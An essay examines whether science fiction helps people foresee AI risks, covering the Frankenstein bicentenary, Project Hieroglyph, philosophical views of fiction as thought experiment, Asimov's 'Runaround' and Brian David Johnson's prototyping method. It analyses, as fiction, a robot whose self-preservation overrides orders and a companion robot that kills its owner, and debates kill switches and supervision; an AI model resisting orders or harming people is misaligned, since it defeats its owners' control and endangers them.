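# Science fiction as foresight and thought experiment about AI: the defenders' case and its critics

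## What defenders claim, from Frankenstein to Project Hieroglyph

Science fiction is set in worlds that differ from the author's own through some change in science or technology. Artificial beings have been among its main subjects since Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and some novelists, philosophers, futurists and scholars argue that such stories help people think about artificial intelligence (AI) and its dangers ahead of time. Critics reply that a story is not evidence about the future. The defenders' main institutional backer has been Arizona State University. In the 2010s it ran a program for the bicentenary of Shelley's novel, as well as Project Hieroglyph, which paired science fiction writers with scientists and engineers.

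### Four claims about science fiction

Defenders of science fiction tend to conflate four claims: that it predicts the future, warns of dangers, inspires people to build things, and shows what is possible. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and evidence for one may not support another.

A prediction, in the strict sense, is a claim that something will happen, by some date or with some probability, which someone can later score. To show that writers predict well, one would have to collect their predictions before anyone knew the outcomes, count the misses along with the hits, and judge how hard the hits were to predict. Few writers offer their work for such a test. Ursula K. Le Guin wrote that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive" in an introduction she added to her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* in 1976. Kim Stanley Robinson, known for novels about Mars and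 climate change, also denies that the genre is prediction. In 2017 he compared it to 3D glasses, with a serious attempt at a possible future in one lens and a metaphor for the present in the other.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist who contributed to both Arizona State projects, says more bluntly in Pluralistic's *Sometimes You Get Lucky* (2022) that writers do not predict the future. He welcomes this, because nothing anyone did would matter if the future were predictable. He also recalls a convention panel that turned to Robert Heinlein's belief in his own predictive powers, so not every writer shares this modesty. Doctorow's earlier Slate essay, *Sci-Fi Doesn't Predict the Future. It Influences It* (2017), compares boastful writers to a marksman who fires a shotgun at a barn and then draws the target around the holes.

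Warnings are harder to assess, because people who heed a warning may prevent what it describes. Good evidence would show that the danger was real, that the story helped readers see it, and that some of them acted differently as a result. False alarms would be evidence against fiction's value as a warning. The evidence that fiction inspires inventions is mostly biographical, such as an engineer naming a book, and it is hard to know what the engineer would have built anyway. Claims about possibility need the least evidence. A coherent imagined case can work as a thought experiment, showing that something could happen or that a principle fails in some circumstance, but it doesn't show how likely the case is. Foresight, in the sense of preparing for several possible futures without saying which will happen, can use warnings and possibilities without relying on forecasts.

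### The Frankenstein bicentenary

*Frankenstein* is the standard example of a warning. Victor Frankenstein, a student at the University of Ingolstadt, assembles a being from parts of corpses and brings it to life. Its looks horrify him and he runs away. The creature learns to speak and read and seeks company, but it meets only disgust and turns to murder. Its victims include Victor's bride. Victor chases it into the Arctic and dies there.

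Arizona State's Frankenstein Bicentennial Project, led by the professors David Guston and Ed Finn, used this plot to start conversations about responsibility in science. Children could follow *Frankenstein200*, an online story with hands-on activities at more than 50 museums and science centers. *Frankenbook* put the novel on the web with notes by more than 60 scholars and other experts, and let readers add their own. In 2017 MIT Press published the printed version, *Frankenstein: Annotated for Scientists, Engineers, and Creators of All Kinds*, which Guston and Finn edited with the ethicist Jason Scott Robert. The physicist Perkowitz (2018) reports in *Frankenstein Turns 200 and Becomes Required Reading for Scientists* that the National Science Foundation funded the effort, and that the book adds well over a hundred notes, seven essays and discussion questions to Shelley's text. In their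 introduction, the editors mention synthetic biology, climate engineering and the spread of computing power through society, and refer to "real and even existential risks".

The journal *Science* followed with a cover, an editorial and a long article in its January 12, 2018 issue. The article, *The Horror that Haunts Science* (Cohen, 2018), describes more than 250 papers in the life sciences that mention the novel by name. One of them, from 2014, is about the application Victor might have sent to an ethics board and whether modern safeguards would have given the story a happier ending. That week's *Science* also carried a news story on existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or at least civilization. *Science Magazine on existential risk* (Haggstrom, 2018) recounts the physicist Max Tegmark's argument in that story that people have always let a technology do its damage first and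 brought it under control afterward, as with fires and then fire extinguishers, and that this is a terrible strategy when the damage might be the end of the world. Tegmark's argument does not depend on Shelley, and the anniversary was at most an occasion for making it.

Much of the bicentenary talk about AI was like that. Carnegie Mellon University's library built a series of events around its first edition of the novel. *Frankenstein's 200th Anniversary Inspires Discussions on Technology, AI* (Dorris, 2017) reports that scholars there were more worried about biased software than about a machine in revolt. Jeffrey Bigham, a computer scientist, described a system that labeled a picture of Hillary Clinton at a rally as a man doing a skateboard trick, because its makers liked skateboarding and had filled the early training data with it. Nothing in the novel resembles this example, and no one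 needs to have read *Frankenstein* to draw the lesson from it.

Megan Halpern, a historian of science, stayed closer to the text. In an essay that Physics Today's *The lessons of Frankenstein* (2018) discusses, she wrote that the creature "was not dangerous until it was abandoned". She suggested that building an intelligent robot might not be a crime, but that building one without taking responsibility for how people use and protect it might be. Halpern takes the cause that the plot gives for the creature's violence and applies it to machines.

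### Restraint, care or control

Whether it is sound to apply *Frankenstein* to AI depends first on what Victor did wrong. If he was wrong to make the creature, the lesson for AI is restraint, and some machines should not be built. If he was wrong only to abandon it, he was free to build it, and his duty began when it came to life.

Renee Anderson, who reviewed the MIT Press edition for Lawfare, traces the two lessons to different versions of Shelley's novel. In the 1831 revision, the creature is evil from the start because its origin is unnatural, and Victor repents of his presumption. In the 1818 version, the creature begins as something like a child, inclined to return kindness, and Victor fails it by refusing to be its parent. The Arizona State editors printed the 1818 text, which better supports the case for care.

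Most of the bicentenary commentators took that side. Its best-known statement is an earlier essay, "Love Your Monsters" (2012), by the French sociologist Bruno Latour. *Revisiting the lessons of Frankenstein* (Koplin and Massie, 2020) argues that Victor's most serious error was to ignore what he would owe the being he was making, and applies this to brain tissue grown from stem cells and to human-animal hybrids. *How We Practice Hope* (Finn, 2021) also reads the novel as a story about creators who do not care for their progeny. The law professor Henry Greely thinks duties of care should be the main guide for bioscience, but adds that scientists must reckon with the public appeal of the other lesson.

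The New Atlantis published the most interesting dissent, in an article on embryo research. It agrees that Victor should have loved his creature, but argues that hubris prevented him. A man who thinks he is founding a new species for his own glory does not see the individual he is making, so the ambition that drives him to build also makes him unfit to be a parent. If that is right, telling ambitious builders to care more is poor advice, and it may sometimes be more responsible not to build at all. The article also criticizes Guston for comparing Victor unfavorably with the rabbi of Jewish legend who made an artificial man, the golem, and kept the means to switch it off. It argues that a kill switch is sensible for an engine but has nothing to do with being a good father.

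That quarrel matters for AI because care for a machine could mean concern for its own welfare, if it has any, or continued supervision for everyone else's sake, and the two may conflict. Halpern's phrasing covers both. *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern "Monsters"?*, a Scientific American article by Adam Briggle, a philosopher at the University of North Texas, shows how loosely the idea can be applied. Briggle wrote that Elon Musk's plan to settle Mars repeated Victor's flight from the creature, whereas OpenAI, which he called Musk's initiative for safer AI, was closer to what Latour had in mind. Musk left OpenAI's board within two months after the article appeared.

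Other contributors faulted Victor for different reasons. The biologist Kevin Esvelt criticized his secrecy, since colleagues could have assessed the risks, and Joey Eschrich of Arizona State criticized his failure to admit a mistake in time. Henk van den Belt, a philosopher who wrote on the novel for *Science*, told van Gills that he found restraint and care both too narrow as readings. A laboratory that used the novel to set its AI policy could decide to ban the work, care for what it builds, install an off switch or work openly, and would need grounds from outside the novel to choose among these.

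Each generation may also put its own fears into the book. Prospect's *Frankenstein, a tale of scientific hubris* (2018) says that the first reviewers treated it as a strange Gothic romance, and that apparently nobody in the nineteenth century drew a lesson from it about the ethics of science. In the article's words, "We have shaped from it the stories that we need." This is hard to reconcile with Doctorow's claim in Slate that the first audiences loved the story because it showed technology mastering people at the height of the Industrial Revolution. He infers their fears from their enthusiasm, while the reviews are direct evidence from the time, though only of what reviewers thought. The record of later alarms is also discouraging. When Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe fertilized a human egg outside the body, *The New York Times* announced that the Frankenstein myth was becoming reality.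 The technique has since helped millions of families have children, and Edwards won a Nobel Prize for it.

In Alphr's *Frankenstein, AI and humanity's love of fearing technology*, the anthropologist Beth Singler made the same complaint about AI. She said in 2018 that few researchers are trying to create life, and that the creature learns through its body, by living near people, while the Go program AlphaGo learned from millions of games against itself. Systems that learn from human writing have since made the comparison closer in one respect, because the creature gets much of its education from books, but her point about scale still holds. The argument from abandonment also has a gap she did not mention. It depends on the creature's inborn readiness to return kindness, a trait Shelley gave it, and nobody can assume that neural networks share it.

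*Womb and Doom* (Briggle, 2018), a review of the MIT Press edition, raises a different difficulty. Victor works alone, so the blame is clearly his, whereas modern technology comes from networks of thousands of specialists, funders and firms. Briggle therefore rejects Doctorow's closing advice to young engineers that what they make is up to them. He expects that a historian who asks who caused some future catastrophe will find that no one did.

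Guston has a fair reply to much of this. He told Smithsonian magazine's *What Frankenstein Can Still Teach Us 200 Years Later* that the novel's messages are "very adaptable" but that it always raises the question of what people owe to the things they create. The book does not need a single moral or an accurate picture of machine learning to get engineering students to discuss that question. But its value then depends on how the discussion affects the students, and there is little evidence about that. Even Perkowitz, an admirer, says only that the edition "could encourage" scientists to consider the impact of their work. In the clearest case of influence in Cohen's article, the story that most people take as a warning was an inspiration. Earl Bakken saw the Boris Karloff film in 1932, at the age of eight, and became interested in combining electricity with medicine. He later founded the company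 Medtronic and developed the first transistorized pacemaker.

### Project Hieroglyph

Arizona State's other venture was meant solely to inspire. Early in 2011 the novelist Neal Stephenson told a conference that the United States had lost the ability to carry out big projects, with the dwindling space program as his chief example. Michael Crow, the university's president, retorted that science fiction writers were the ones who had been "slacking off". Stephenson took him to mean that scientists and engineers were ready to work, but writers had stopped giving them visions worth working on.

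In *Innovation Starvation*, his 2011 article on the episode, Stephenson describes two theories he had heard from the audience. The first, the Inspiration Theory, is that science fiction draws people into science and engineering, which he thought true and somewhat obvious. The second, the Hieroglyph Theory, is that a good story gives a detailed picture of a world with a new invention, and the invention can become what Jim Karkanias of Microsoft Research called a hieroglyph, a simple symbol whose significance everyone agrees on. Isaac Asimov's robot and Heinlein's rocket ship are examples. In a large laboratory, each of several hundred people sees only a small part of the problem. Stephenson argues that if they all share the same picture of the finished thing, they can coordinate more or less by themselves, as traders do in a market, with less need for orders from above.

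The university's Center for Science and the Imagination, directed by Finn, took on the project. (Brian David Johnson, a futurist who uses short stories as a planning method, has also held a post at the university.) Finn argued in ASU News' *Hieroglyph teams up writers, researchers to turn sci-fi into reality* that stories can show how an invention fits into a society, an economy and people's lives, and that this is often the missing element in making a new idea real. For the pilot project, Stephenson asked Keith Hjelmstad, a structural engineer at the university, how tall a structure could be. They concluded that a 20-kilometer tower of high-grade steel might be feasible within a few decades. Stephenson's story about building it opens the anthology *Hieroglyph: Stories and Visions for a Better Future*, which Finn and Kathryn Cramer edited and William Morrow published in 2014.

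The tower is a good test of the theory, and the result is mixed. Hjelmstad said the question immediately excited his students and colleagues, and aerospace engineers, climatologists and architects joined in. But the idea predates the story. In his article, Stephenson credits it to Geoffrey Landis and Vincent Denis, who in 2003 proposed a steel tower of the same height so that rockets launched from the top could carry twice the payload. The story publicized their proposal and got people to develop it further, but no such tower exists.

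*Innovation Starvation* also gives reasons to doubt its own remedy. Most of the article blames managers who cannot take risks, shareholders who sue, and quick searches that kill an idea by turning up some earlier attempt. Experts already had a vision for the space shuttle's external fuel tanks and campaigned for years to keep them in orbit as building material, but NASA, for technical and political reasons, let every one burn up. Doctorow's Slate essay adds that a lack of imagination seldom holds an invention back, since people drew helicopters for centuries before engines and metallurgy made one possible. He still leaves fiction a role, because people can choose how to build and use a technology even when they cannot choose whether it arrives. A harsher criticism is that stories can inspire people to build the wrong things. The novelist Charles Stross argued in 2023 that technology billionaires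 had taken the science fiction of their youth as a shopping list.

The anthology deliberately offers very little on AI risk. Smithsonian magazine's *Dear Science Fiction Writers* quotes Stephenson's rule for contributors: "no hackers, no hyperspace and no holocaust". An editor who excludes catastrophes in advance cannot count their absence as a finding or claim to have anticipated any. Shenoy (2016), in *Innovation starvation, Hieroglyph, and stories to Get Big Stuff Done*, went through many of the stories and noted with approval that "there are no evil robots anywhere!" The stories do include robots, such as the autonomous 3D printers that Doctorow's story sends to the Moon to make building materials, and others have drones that carry an unregulated network or track elephant poachers. These machines are tools that people use, and none of the plots Shenoy summarizes depends on a machine whose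 aims conflict with those of its makers.

When a story becomes a hieroglyph, a symbol on which engineers agree, some of its meaning can be lost. Asimov's robot became such a symbol, but the symbol leaves out the difficulty of controlling robots, which his stories explore. Many of them are about rules for machines that lead to results nobody intended, and when he died in 1992 a leading computer engineering journal credited him with highlighting the difficulty of keeping "reliable control over semi-autonomous machines".

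### Stories commissioned about AI

Later commissions have dealt with AI directly. In 2016 Future Tense, a partnership of Arizona State, the think tank New America and *Slate*, published Paolo Bacigalupi's "Mika Model", in which a companion robot admits to killing its owner and a detective has to decide whether the case is murder or a faulty product. *Slate* ran it with a response by a specialist in robotics law. The story is much darker than the hopeful depictions of machines in Hieroglyph, which Arizona State also sponsored. Bacigalupi raises the legal question without claiming that such a killing is likely.

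The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark helped to found, ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022 with up to $100,000 in prizes, and announced the winners that summer. Entrants had to describe the year 2045 in a world where artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area, had existed for at least five years and things were going well. Each entry combined a timeline, short stories about daily life and answers to set questions, including how people in that world had kept such powerful systems safe. Because the rules required a good outcome, the winning entries are not evidence of how likely such an outcome is. But entrants did have to explain how disaster was avoided, which Hieroglyph's rule had let its writers skip.

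## Philosophers who treat fiction as thought experiment

Entrants in the Future of Life Institute's contest had to describe a coherent world, whether or not it was likely. Several philosophers think people can learn from such descriptions, since philosophy already relies on made-up cases. In the trolley problem, for example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. The case can challenge the principle that killing is always wrong even if no such trolley exists.

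### From experiments to novels

The philosopher Catherine Elgin makes the boldest claim, that "works of fiction are thought experiments" and advance understanding in the same way as other thought experiments (quoted in Uckelman, 2024, *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*). *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* (Borstner and Todorović, 2025) reconstructs her argument, which starts from laboratory experiments. A scientist isolates one factor and holds the rest fixed to see its effect. A thought experimenter does this in imagination, fixing the laws and starting conditions and working out what would happen. Elgin argues that a novelist does the same at greater length.

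Elgin thinks all three activities work by exemplification, by which she means that an item both has a feature and refers to it, as a fabric swatch does with its color. All paint is viscous to some degree, but Jackson Pollock's drips and spatters draw attention to it. An item exemplifies only some of its features, and Elgin uses this to explain how a strictly false scientific model can still give insight. By the same reasoning, an Asimov story could be wrong about how robots' brains work and still exemplify a conflict between two instructions. But a swatch is informative about a bolt of cloth because it was cut from that bolt. A story about the future has no such connection to the future, so readers have to find out separately whether the pattern it exemplifies occurs outside the book.

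In *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) draw on psychology to argue that philosophers and novelists use the same mental capacities. Both imagine future events and reason about counterfactuals, which means changing one link in a chain of events and following the consequences. But stories, they argue, are longer and engage the emotions. An absorbed reader feels present in the story, an effect psychologists call transportation, and can sense how hard it would be to live by a principle. Their example is an episode of *Battlestar Galactica* in which the last humans suspect that an enemy is tracking them through one of their own ships. They destroy the ship, although it may have 1,345 people aboard, and save almost 48,000. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost is far higher than in the trolley case, yet the decision still troubles the president, who keeps a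 paper with the ship's name on her desk.

They also compare a novel with a philosophy paper on the same subject. In Daniel Galouye's *Simulacron-3* (1964), computer scientists simulate a world of conscious people to save on market research. One scientist disappears, a colleague finds that nobody else remembers the man, and the scientists' world turns out to be a simulation too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that either we are very probably living in a simulation or future generations will never run any, perhaps because they die out first. According to De Smedt and De Cruz, Bostrom echoes Galouye's conclusion, but only fiction writers consider what the makers of a simulation owe the beings inside it and whether those beings have souls.

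They are right about the ethics, but they overstate the agreement. Galouye describes a single imagined case, a simulation inside another simulation, which shows at most that people could live in one without knowing it. Bostrom gets "very probably" from a calculation that has no equivalent in Galouye's plot. If simulated minds vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, people who can't tell which kind they are should assume they are simulated.

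### Illustration or philosophy

How far a story can support a philosophical conclusion depends on whether it only illustrates an argument or makes part of the argument itself. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who also writes science fiction, thinks stories can make part of the argument. In *Science Fiction as Philosophy* (2019), he counts as philosophy anything that pushes people to reconsider fundamental questions, not just argument. His example is the principle that in an emergency one should save as many lives as possible. It sounds reasonable until one imagines five people in a hideout who will survive only if someone kills a crying baby. He thinks a philosopher's one-paragraph case is a start and a richly imagined story goes further, though fiction and abstract essays are each incomplete without the other.

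De Cruz, De Smedt and Schwitzgebel (2020) later turned the disagreement into a story, *Introductory Dispute Concerning Science Fiction, Philosophy, and the Nutritional Content of Maraschino Cherries*, in which characters with their first names argue in a hotel bar. "Johan" thinks that fiction decorates an idea as a paper umbrella decorates a cocktail, and that philosophers should do without it where possible. "Helen" thinks that human minds need the help. A superhuman genius might grasp from an abstract description how awful a government with the power to rewrite history would be, but everyone else is better off reading *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. "Eric" goes further and says that examples are central to philosophy and abstract principles are the crutch. Thomas Jefferson and his friends could all agree that "all men are created equal" while disagreeing about slavery and the vote, so the sentence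 meant little until someone applied it to cases. The real De Smedt does not share Johan's opinion, and The New Republic describes him as playing devil's advocate.

Ben Blumson's *Fact, Fiction and Fantasy* argues that all knowledge from fiction is modal, meaning that it concerns what is possible or necessary. His reasoning is that all knowledge from fiction comes from imagination, and all knowledge from imagination is modal. Readers of Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* can learn that an anarchist utopia is possible, but not that there is one. Novels also contain plain facts, but readers who learn these are relying on the author's testimony, as they would with a history book.

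Some modal knowledge is conditional. From *Animal Farm*, Blumson says, one can learn that any revolution of a certain type must end in dictatorship. Only history can show that the Russian Revolution was of that type. He also allows that readers can learn how probable an ending is, given the story's premise. This is less than a forecaster needs, because

P(premise and ending) = P(premise) × P(ending given premise).

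Suppose a novelist convinces readers that a certain kind of machine would turn on its owners nine times in ten. If the chance that anyone will build such a machine is one in a thousand, the probability that both happen is 0.0009. The novel bears only on the first probability, that the machine would turn on its owners if it were built.

Blumson takes no position on how reliable imagination is as a guide to possibility. A reader can easily follow a story without noticing that it makes no sense. If the story is about a machine, it helps to write down how the machine works and check it.

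### A robot that circles its goal

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, go to a disused mining station on Mercury. The equipment that protects them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a selenium pool 17 miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and Donovan's map shows it circling the pool.

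Asimov's robots have three rules. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first rule. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others. Orders therefore outrank self-preservation, but the manufacturer did not make this ranking strict. Each rule sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and the robot follows the strongest. The robot Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so its makers gave the third rule extra strength. Donovan thought the errand was routine and gave the order casually, which left the second rule weak. Carbon monoxide near the pool corrodes iron robots, and the danger grows as Speedy approaches, strengthening the third rule's potential until it equals the second's at a certain distance.

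A toy model, with numbers invented for the purpose, shows that this makes sense. Let the order pull the robot toward the pool with a constant strength of 2, and let the danger push it away with a strength of 20/r, where r is its distance from the pool. The two are equal when

2 = 20/r, so r = 10.

At r = 20 the push is 1, and the robot moves in. At r = 5 the push is 4, and it backs away. From either side it settles at r = 10. Every point on the circle at that distance is equally good, so the robot can go around it forever.

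The same model explains why the engineers' first remedy fails. To drive Speedy out of its loop, they throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. If the gas raises the push to 30/r, the balance moves out to r = 15, then returns to 10 once the gas drifts away. Powell realizes that working on these two rules can only shift the balance. A firmer order at the outset would have prevented the trouble. If the edge of the pool is at r = 1, where the push is 20, any order stronger than 20 gets the robot there. But by now Speedy is reciting Gilbert and Sullivan and does not respond to orders. Powell walks out into the deadly sunlight, the first rule overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him to safety.

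The story is a counterexample to the claim that clear rules are enough to make a machine do what people want. Uckelman's paper gives a scheme for such arguments, devised by the philosopher Sören Häggqvist, which fits this case:

1. A robot like Speedy is possible.
2. If clear rules are enough, such a robot would do what its owners want.
3. Such a robot would not do what its owners want.
4. So clear rules are not enough.

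The argument is valid, and one case is enough because it attacks a general claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* mentions the name "necessity refuters" for thought experiments of this type, which describe a possible exception to something that supposedly must be so.

A defender of rules could answer that Speedy's rules were clear and that the manufacturer failed to build them in faithfully. That is fair, and it means the story refutes only the claim that clear wording is enough. But strict priority among the rules would have sent a robot worth as much as a battleship into corrosive gas on a casual errand, which is what the makers strengthened the third rule to prevent.

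Neither the story nor the toy model shows how often robots would fail in this way. With the edge of the pool at r = 1, the model's robot gets stuck whenever the order is weaker than 20, so the failure rate on such errands is the share of orders weaker than 20, which the model does not specify. Estimating the rate for real robots would require records of how people give orders and how dangerous the errands are, as well as evidence that real machines weigh their instructions against each other at all. Asimov chose a weak order because his plot needed the robot to get stuck. The refutation holds whether such failures happen once in ten errands or once in a million, so it survives Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to treating events in a story as evidence about the real world, though anyone who cited Speedy to show that robots are likely to go wrong would be making that mistake.

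### Objections and replies

An author can make anything happen in a story, as De Cruz and her colleagues show in their dialogue by making Eric vanish from the table mid-dispute. Johan complains that a writer can also give the other side a bad argument or an unappealing spokesman. Helen replies that fiction can leave a question open and include details that surprise even its author.

Blumson gives a better answer by imagining that Orwell had ended *Animal Farm* with the pig Napoleon ruling wisely and the animals living happily ever after. Readers would not conclude that Stalin had ruled wisely, because they could check that ending against the premises set out at the start of the story and see that it was impossible, or very improbable. Uckelman likewise treats a plot as an argument in which the characters' motives are the premises and each action has to follow from them. A wizard who turns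 up unannounced just when the heroes need him is the same kind of flaw as a theory that a philosopher introduces without warning at the last moment.

This reply holds only to the extent that readers can check what happens in the story. Anyone can confirm the circling in "Runaround" with a little arithmetic, but readers can't check the rescue that way. Powell himself does not know whether the first rule will still work on a robot in Speedy's state, and it works because Asimov decided that it would.

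A plot can follow from its premises even if nothing supports them. Uckelman considers this an advantage, because a novelist can stipulate that people travel faster than light, while a philosopher has to justify her assumptions, and then the assumptions behind those, and may never get to the interesting part. But a story in which Q follows from P supports only the statement "if P, then Q". Concluding Q also requires reasons to believe P, which the novelist doesn't have to give.

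Uckelman considers why anyone should trust knowledge that comes from false premises. She replies that it is still interesting to learn what would follow from them, and that human nature is the same in invented worlds, so lessons about how people react also apply to ours. Her second reply holds for Donovan in "Runaround", who gives a careless order because the job looks routine, but not for the robot Speedy, whose nature Asimov made up.

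Borstner and Todorović worry instead that vivid detail persuades readers without giving them reasons. In one experiment, people decided whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Liberals were more willing when the victim was named Chip Ellsworth III than when he was named Tyrone Payton, and conservatives showed the opposite pattern. If a name can sway readers in a few sentences, a novel's detailed characters should sway them far more. Borstner and Todorović compare two works by Le Guin. In "The Matter of Seggri", a planet has 16 women for every man, and the women keep men out of education, supposedly for the men's own good, with excuses that men on Earth have used about women. In a satire on vegetarians, Le Guin describes in gory detail how people slaughter vegetables. Borstner and Todorović think she is right in the first and wrong in the second, where she overlooks that raising animals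 for meat kills more plants than eating plants directly. Both works stir the reader's sympathy, so readers can't rely on sympathy to tell the good argument from the bad one.

Defenders reply that short cases have the same defect. The experiment with the names used a bare scenario, not a novel, and even professional philosophers judge trolley cases differently depending on the order in which they read them. De Smedt and De Cruz suggest that some of the details philosophers cut may matter to the right answer. Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* gives the example of the Ticking Bomb case, in which torturing a suspect is the only way to stop an attack. Many people conclude from it that torture is permissible in principle, but the case omits that torture is a poor way to get true information, because victims will say anything to make it stop. A novel can include such facts, though Fisher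 adds that it has to reflect real conditions to be useful. The reply shows that omitting details can mislead as badly as adding them, but it gives no reason to think that readers of novels are less biased than readers of short cases.

Perhaps a careful summary would do as well as the story. Borstner and Todorović condense "The Matter of Seggri" to a paragraph and argue that the summary makes the same point without the distractions. The toy model condenses "Runaround" in much the same way. Their argument holds when the purpose is to refute a general claim, since 2 = 20/r is as good a counterexample as the whole of "Runaround" and much easier to check.

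But whoever writes the summary has to know what to include. Borstner and Todorović concede that the choice of relevant details is open to bias, and that a reader who already knows which ones matter may not need the exercise. The model also leaves out where its numbers come from. In the story, the push is strong because a company wanted to protect an expensive product, and the pull is weak because a man in no hurry spoke casually. Each decision was sensible by itself, and the engineers needed hours to see how the two had combined. An engineer who read this might look for similar combinations in real machines, so the story would have given her a hypothesis to test. Critics of the claim that literature provides knowledge say that it never supplies more than hypotheses. Vidmar, in *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction*, answers that hypotheses are valuable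 in themselves.

### Do stories improve judgment?

De Smedt and De Cruz claim that long, moving stories help people judge the consequences of a principle better than short cases do. Experiments could test this claim, but none of the studies they cite does. In one, people who had read fiction showed less need for cognitive closure, the wish for a quick and definite answer, than people who had read nonfiction of similar length and difficulty. In another, fiction increased empathy over time in readers who were absorbed in the story and reduced it in readers who were not. Openness and empathy may help someone judge well, but they are not the same as good judgment. The paper's other evidence is interviews with four philosophically trained writers of speculative fiction, all of whom thought that fiction had a special philosophical value. People who had tried writing such fiction and given up might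 have answered differently.

Research on what readers believe is less encouraging. De Smedt and De Cruz themselves cite a study in which people read made-up facts in stories and afterward claimed to have known them all along. Borstner and Todorović describe another in which two groups read the same story, but only one knew it was fiction. That group was more likely to accept false statements in the story, such as that mental illness is contagious. The philosopher Gregory Currie, in a summary in his *Papers on learning from fiction*, says there is little evidence even for the common belief that literature gives insight into the mind.

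Borstner and Todorović note that few studies have examined the intuitions that fiction produces about thought experiments. A direct test would randomly assign people to read a full story, a one-paragraph version or a bare statement of the principle, and then have them judge new cases. Researchers could measure whether the story's readers were less easily swayed by a victim's name or by the order of the cases, without having to settle which moral judgments are correct.

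## Brian David Johnson's method of planning with stories

The futurist Brian David Johnson wants people to write fiction, while philosophers who defend it mostly have its readers in mind. His job at the chip maker Intel was to describe how people would use computers in 2021, and he combined fieldwork, technical research and trend data with short stories. He developed the storytelling into a method called science fiction prototyping, in which engineers or students base a story, film or comic on current research. In *Science Fiction Prototyping*, he recommends the method for exploring what a technology would do in the real world and for developing new products.

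Johnson told the magazine Farsight that he had written very dark stories about technologies Intel was building and shown the stories to its engineers. One colleague was so upset at the thought of someone using such a technology to cause harm that he walked out of the meeting. Johnson called scenario planning, in which organizations describe several alternative futures, "bloodless" because it generally misses how messy and cruel people can be. He also said that nobody can train a person to be Isaac Asimov, but an organization can teach its staff a procedure and repeat it every year.

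### Five steps and some churchgoing robots

A blog post about Johnson's book, also called *Science Fiction Prototyping*, lists the method's five steps and quotes his goal, "to start a conversation about technology and the future". This goal makes the method a form of foresight, even if the product in the story never exists. His own story "Nebulous Mechanisms" (2009) shows how the steps work.

The writer begins by choosing a piece of research and building a believable world around it. Johnson chose a 2008 paper by Egerton, Callaghan and Clarke on giving household robots some irrationality so that they adapt better to complicated surroundings. Suppose a robot has a five-minute route to the kitchen and wrongly estimates that another takes six. It will discover that the second route actually takes three minutes only if it sometimes picks the one that seems slower. Johnson set his story in a mine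 on Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt.

Next, the writer imagines the technology's first effect on people, preferably an unexpected one. In "Nebulous Mechanisms", the robots from the mine have started going to church on Sundays, and a character investigates why. The writer then works out the consequences, good and bad. Here, the writer might ask whether the mine loses production and whether the other worshippers welcome the robots. Fourth, the writer considers what people have to change. The mine's owners could remove the irrationality and lose the adaptability that came with it, or keep robots that nobody can fully predict. Finally, the writer asks what the story has taught about the real technology. A designer of household robots might conclude that owners need some way to tell a useful quirk from a fault.

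That conclusion is sensible, and an engineer focused on mapping houses might have missed it. But research on mapping gives no reason to expect robots to take up religion. Johnson chose that effect, and his five steps include no test of whether a surprise is worth preparing for or only makes a good story.

### The method in the classroom

Kohno and Johnson (2011), in *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education*, report a trial of the method in an optional computer security course for senior undergraduates at the University of Washington. Groups of up to three students chose an emerging technology that affected people in complicated ways and that someone might want to attack. One suggestion was a monitor that would let parents follow a diabetic child's blood sugar over the internet. The complications could include a controlling parent, a false alarm caused by a bug, or a child who wants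 to sneak a cookie.

Kohno and Johnson thought that students would learn most from planning a story, so they asked for outlines instead of finished prose. The outlines had five parts that closely matched Johnson's steps. Each group also wrote two or three pages about what it had learned from the exercise, mainly about security.

The course already covered threat modeling, the practice of listing a system's possible attackers and how they might get in. Kohno and Johnson argue that stories help students notice when a product needs such an analysis, and that stories reveal problems the analysis can miss. For instance, tattooing passwords on patients with wireless implants might look like a good solution until someone points out that the tattoos could remind patients of concentration camps. The example is good, but it comes from an earlier paper on implants that Kohno co-wrote. Kohno and Johnson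 name the technologies their students picked, including prosthetics and autonomous vehicles, but they don't describe any risk that a group discovered by plotting a story.

As evidence that the method worked, they offer student comments and their own impressions. One student found the process "very informative, in addition to being fun and rewarding". No comparison group did a conventional assignment, and Johnson was evaluating a method he had invented. The written reflections were coursework, and the instructions asked students how their understanding had evolved, so a student who had learned nothing had little reason to say so.

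Kohno and Johnson report some problems. A few students were surprised by the amount of creative writing in a computer science course, and they got the full details only after the deadline for dropping it. A finished outline can also explore only one or two issues in depth, so the instructors considered having future students write several short scenes instead. Covering so few issues is a serious limitation in security, where an attacker may need only one weakness that the story left out.

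More recent evidence comes from more places but has the same defects. Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Report*, describe courses at six institutions in the United States and Canada that used a computing ethics textbook with twelve science fiction stories. Students mostly read and discussed stories, although one course offered optional creative writing. The argument for using stories is that readers have to notice the ethical problem themselves, because it comes up while the characters are busy with something else, whereas a case study has already identified it.

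At the University of Illinois Chicago, about 75% of students reported more empathy or compassion by the end of the course. Students at Carleton University rated their course 4.73 out of 5. At the University of Kentucky, many students skipped the textbook's chapters but read its stories. Some students in Chicago complained that the course was "too much like an English class", and some at Simmons University were frustrated when a story contrived an ethical gray area. Three of the six authors also wrote the textbook. None of the six accounts compares students who read stories with students who worked from case studies, so they don't show whether the stories made students better at noticing problems.

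### Threatcasting

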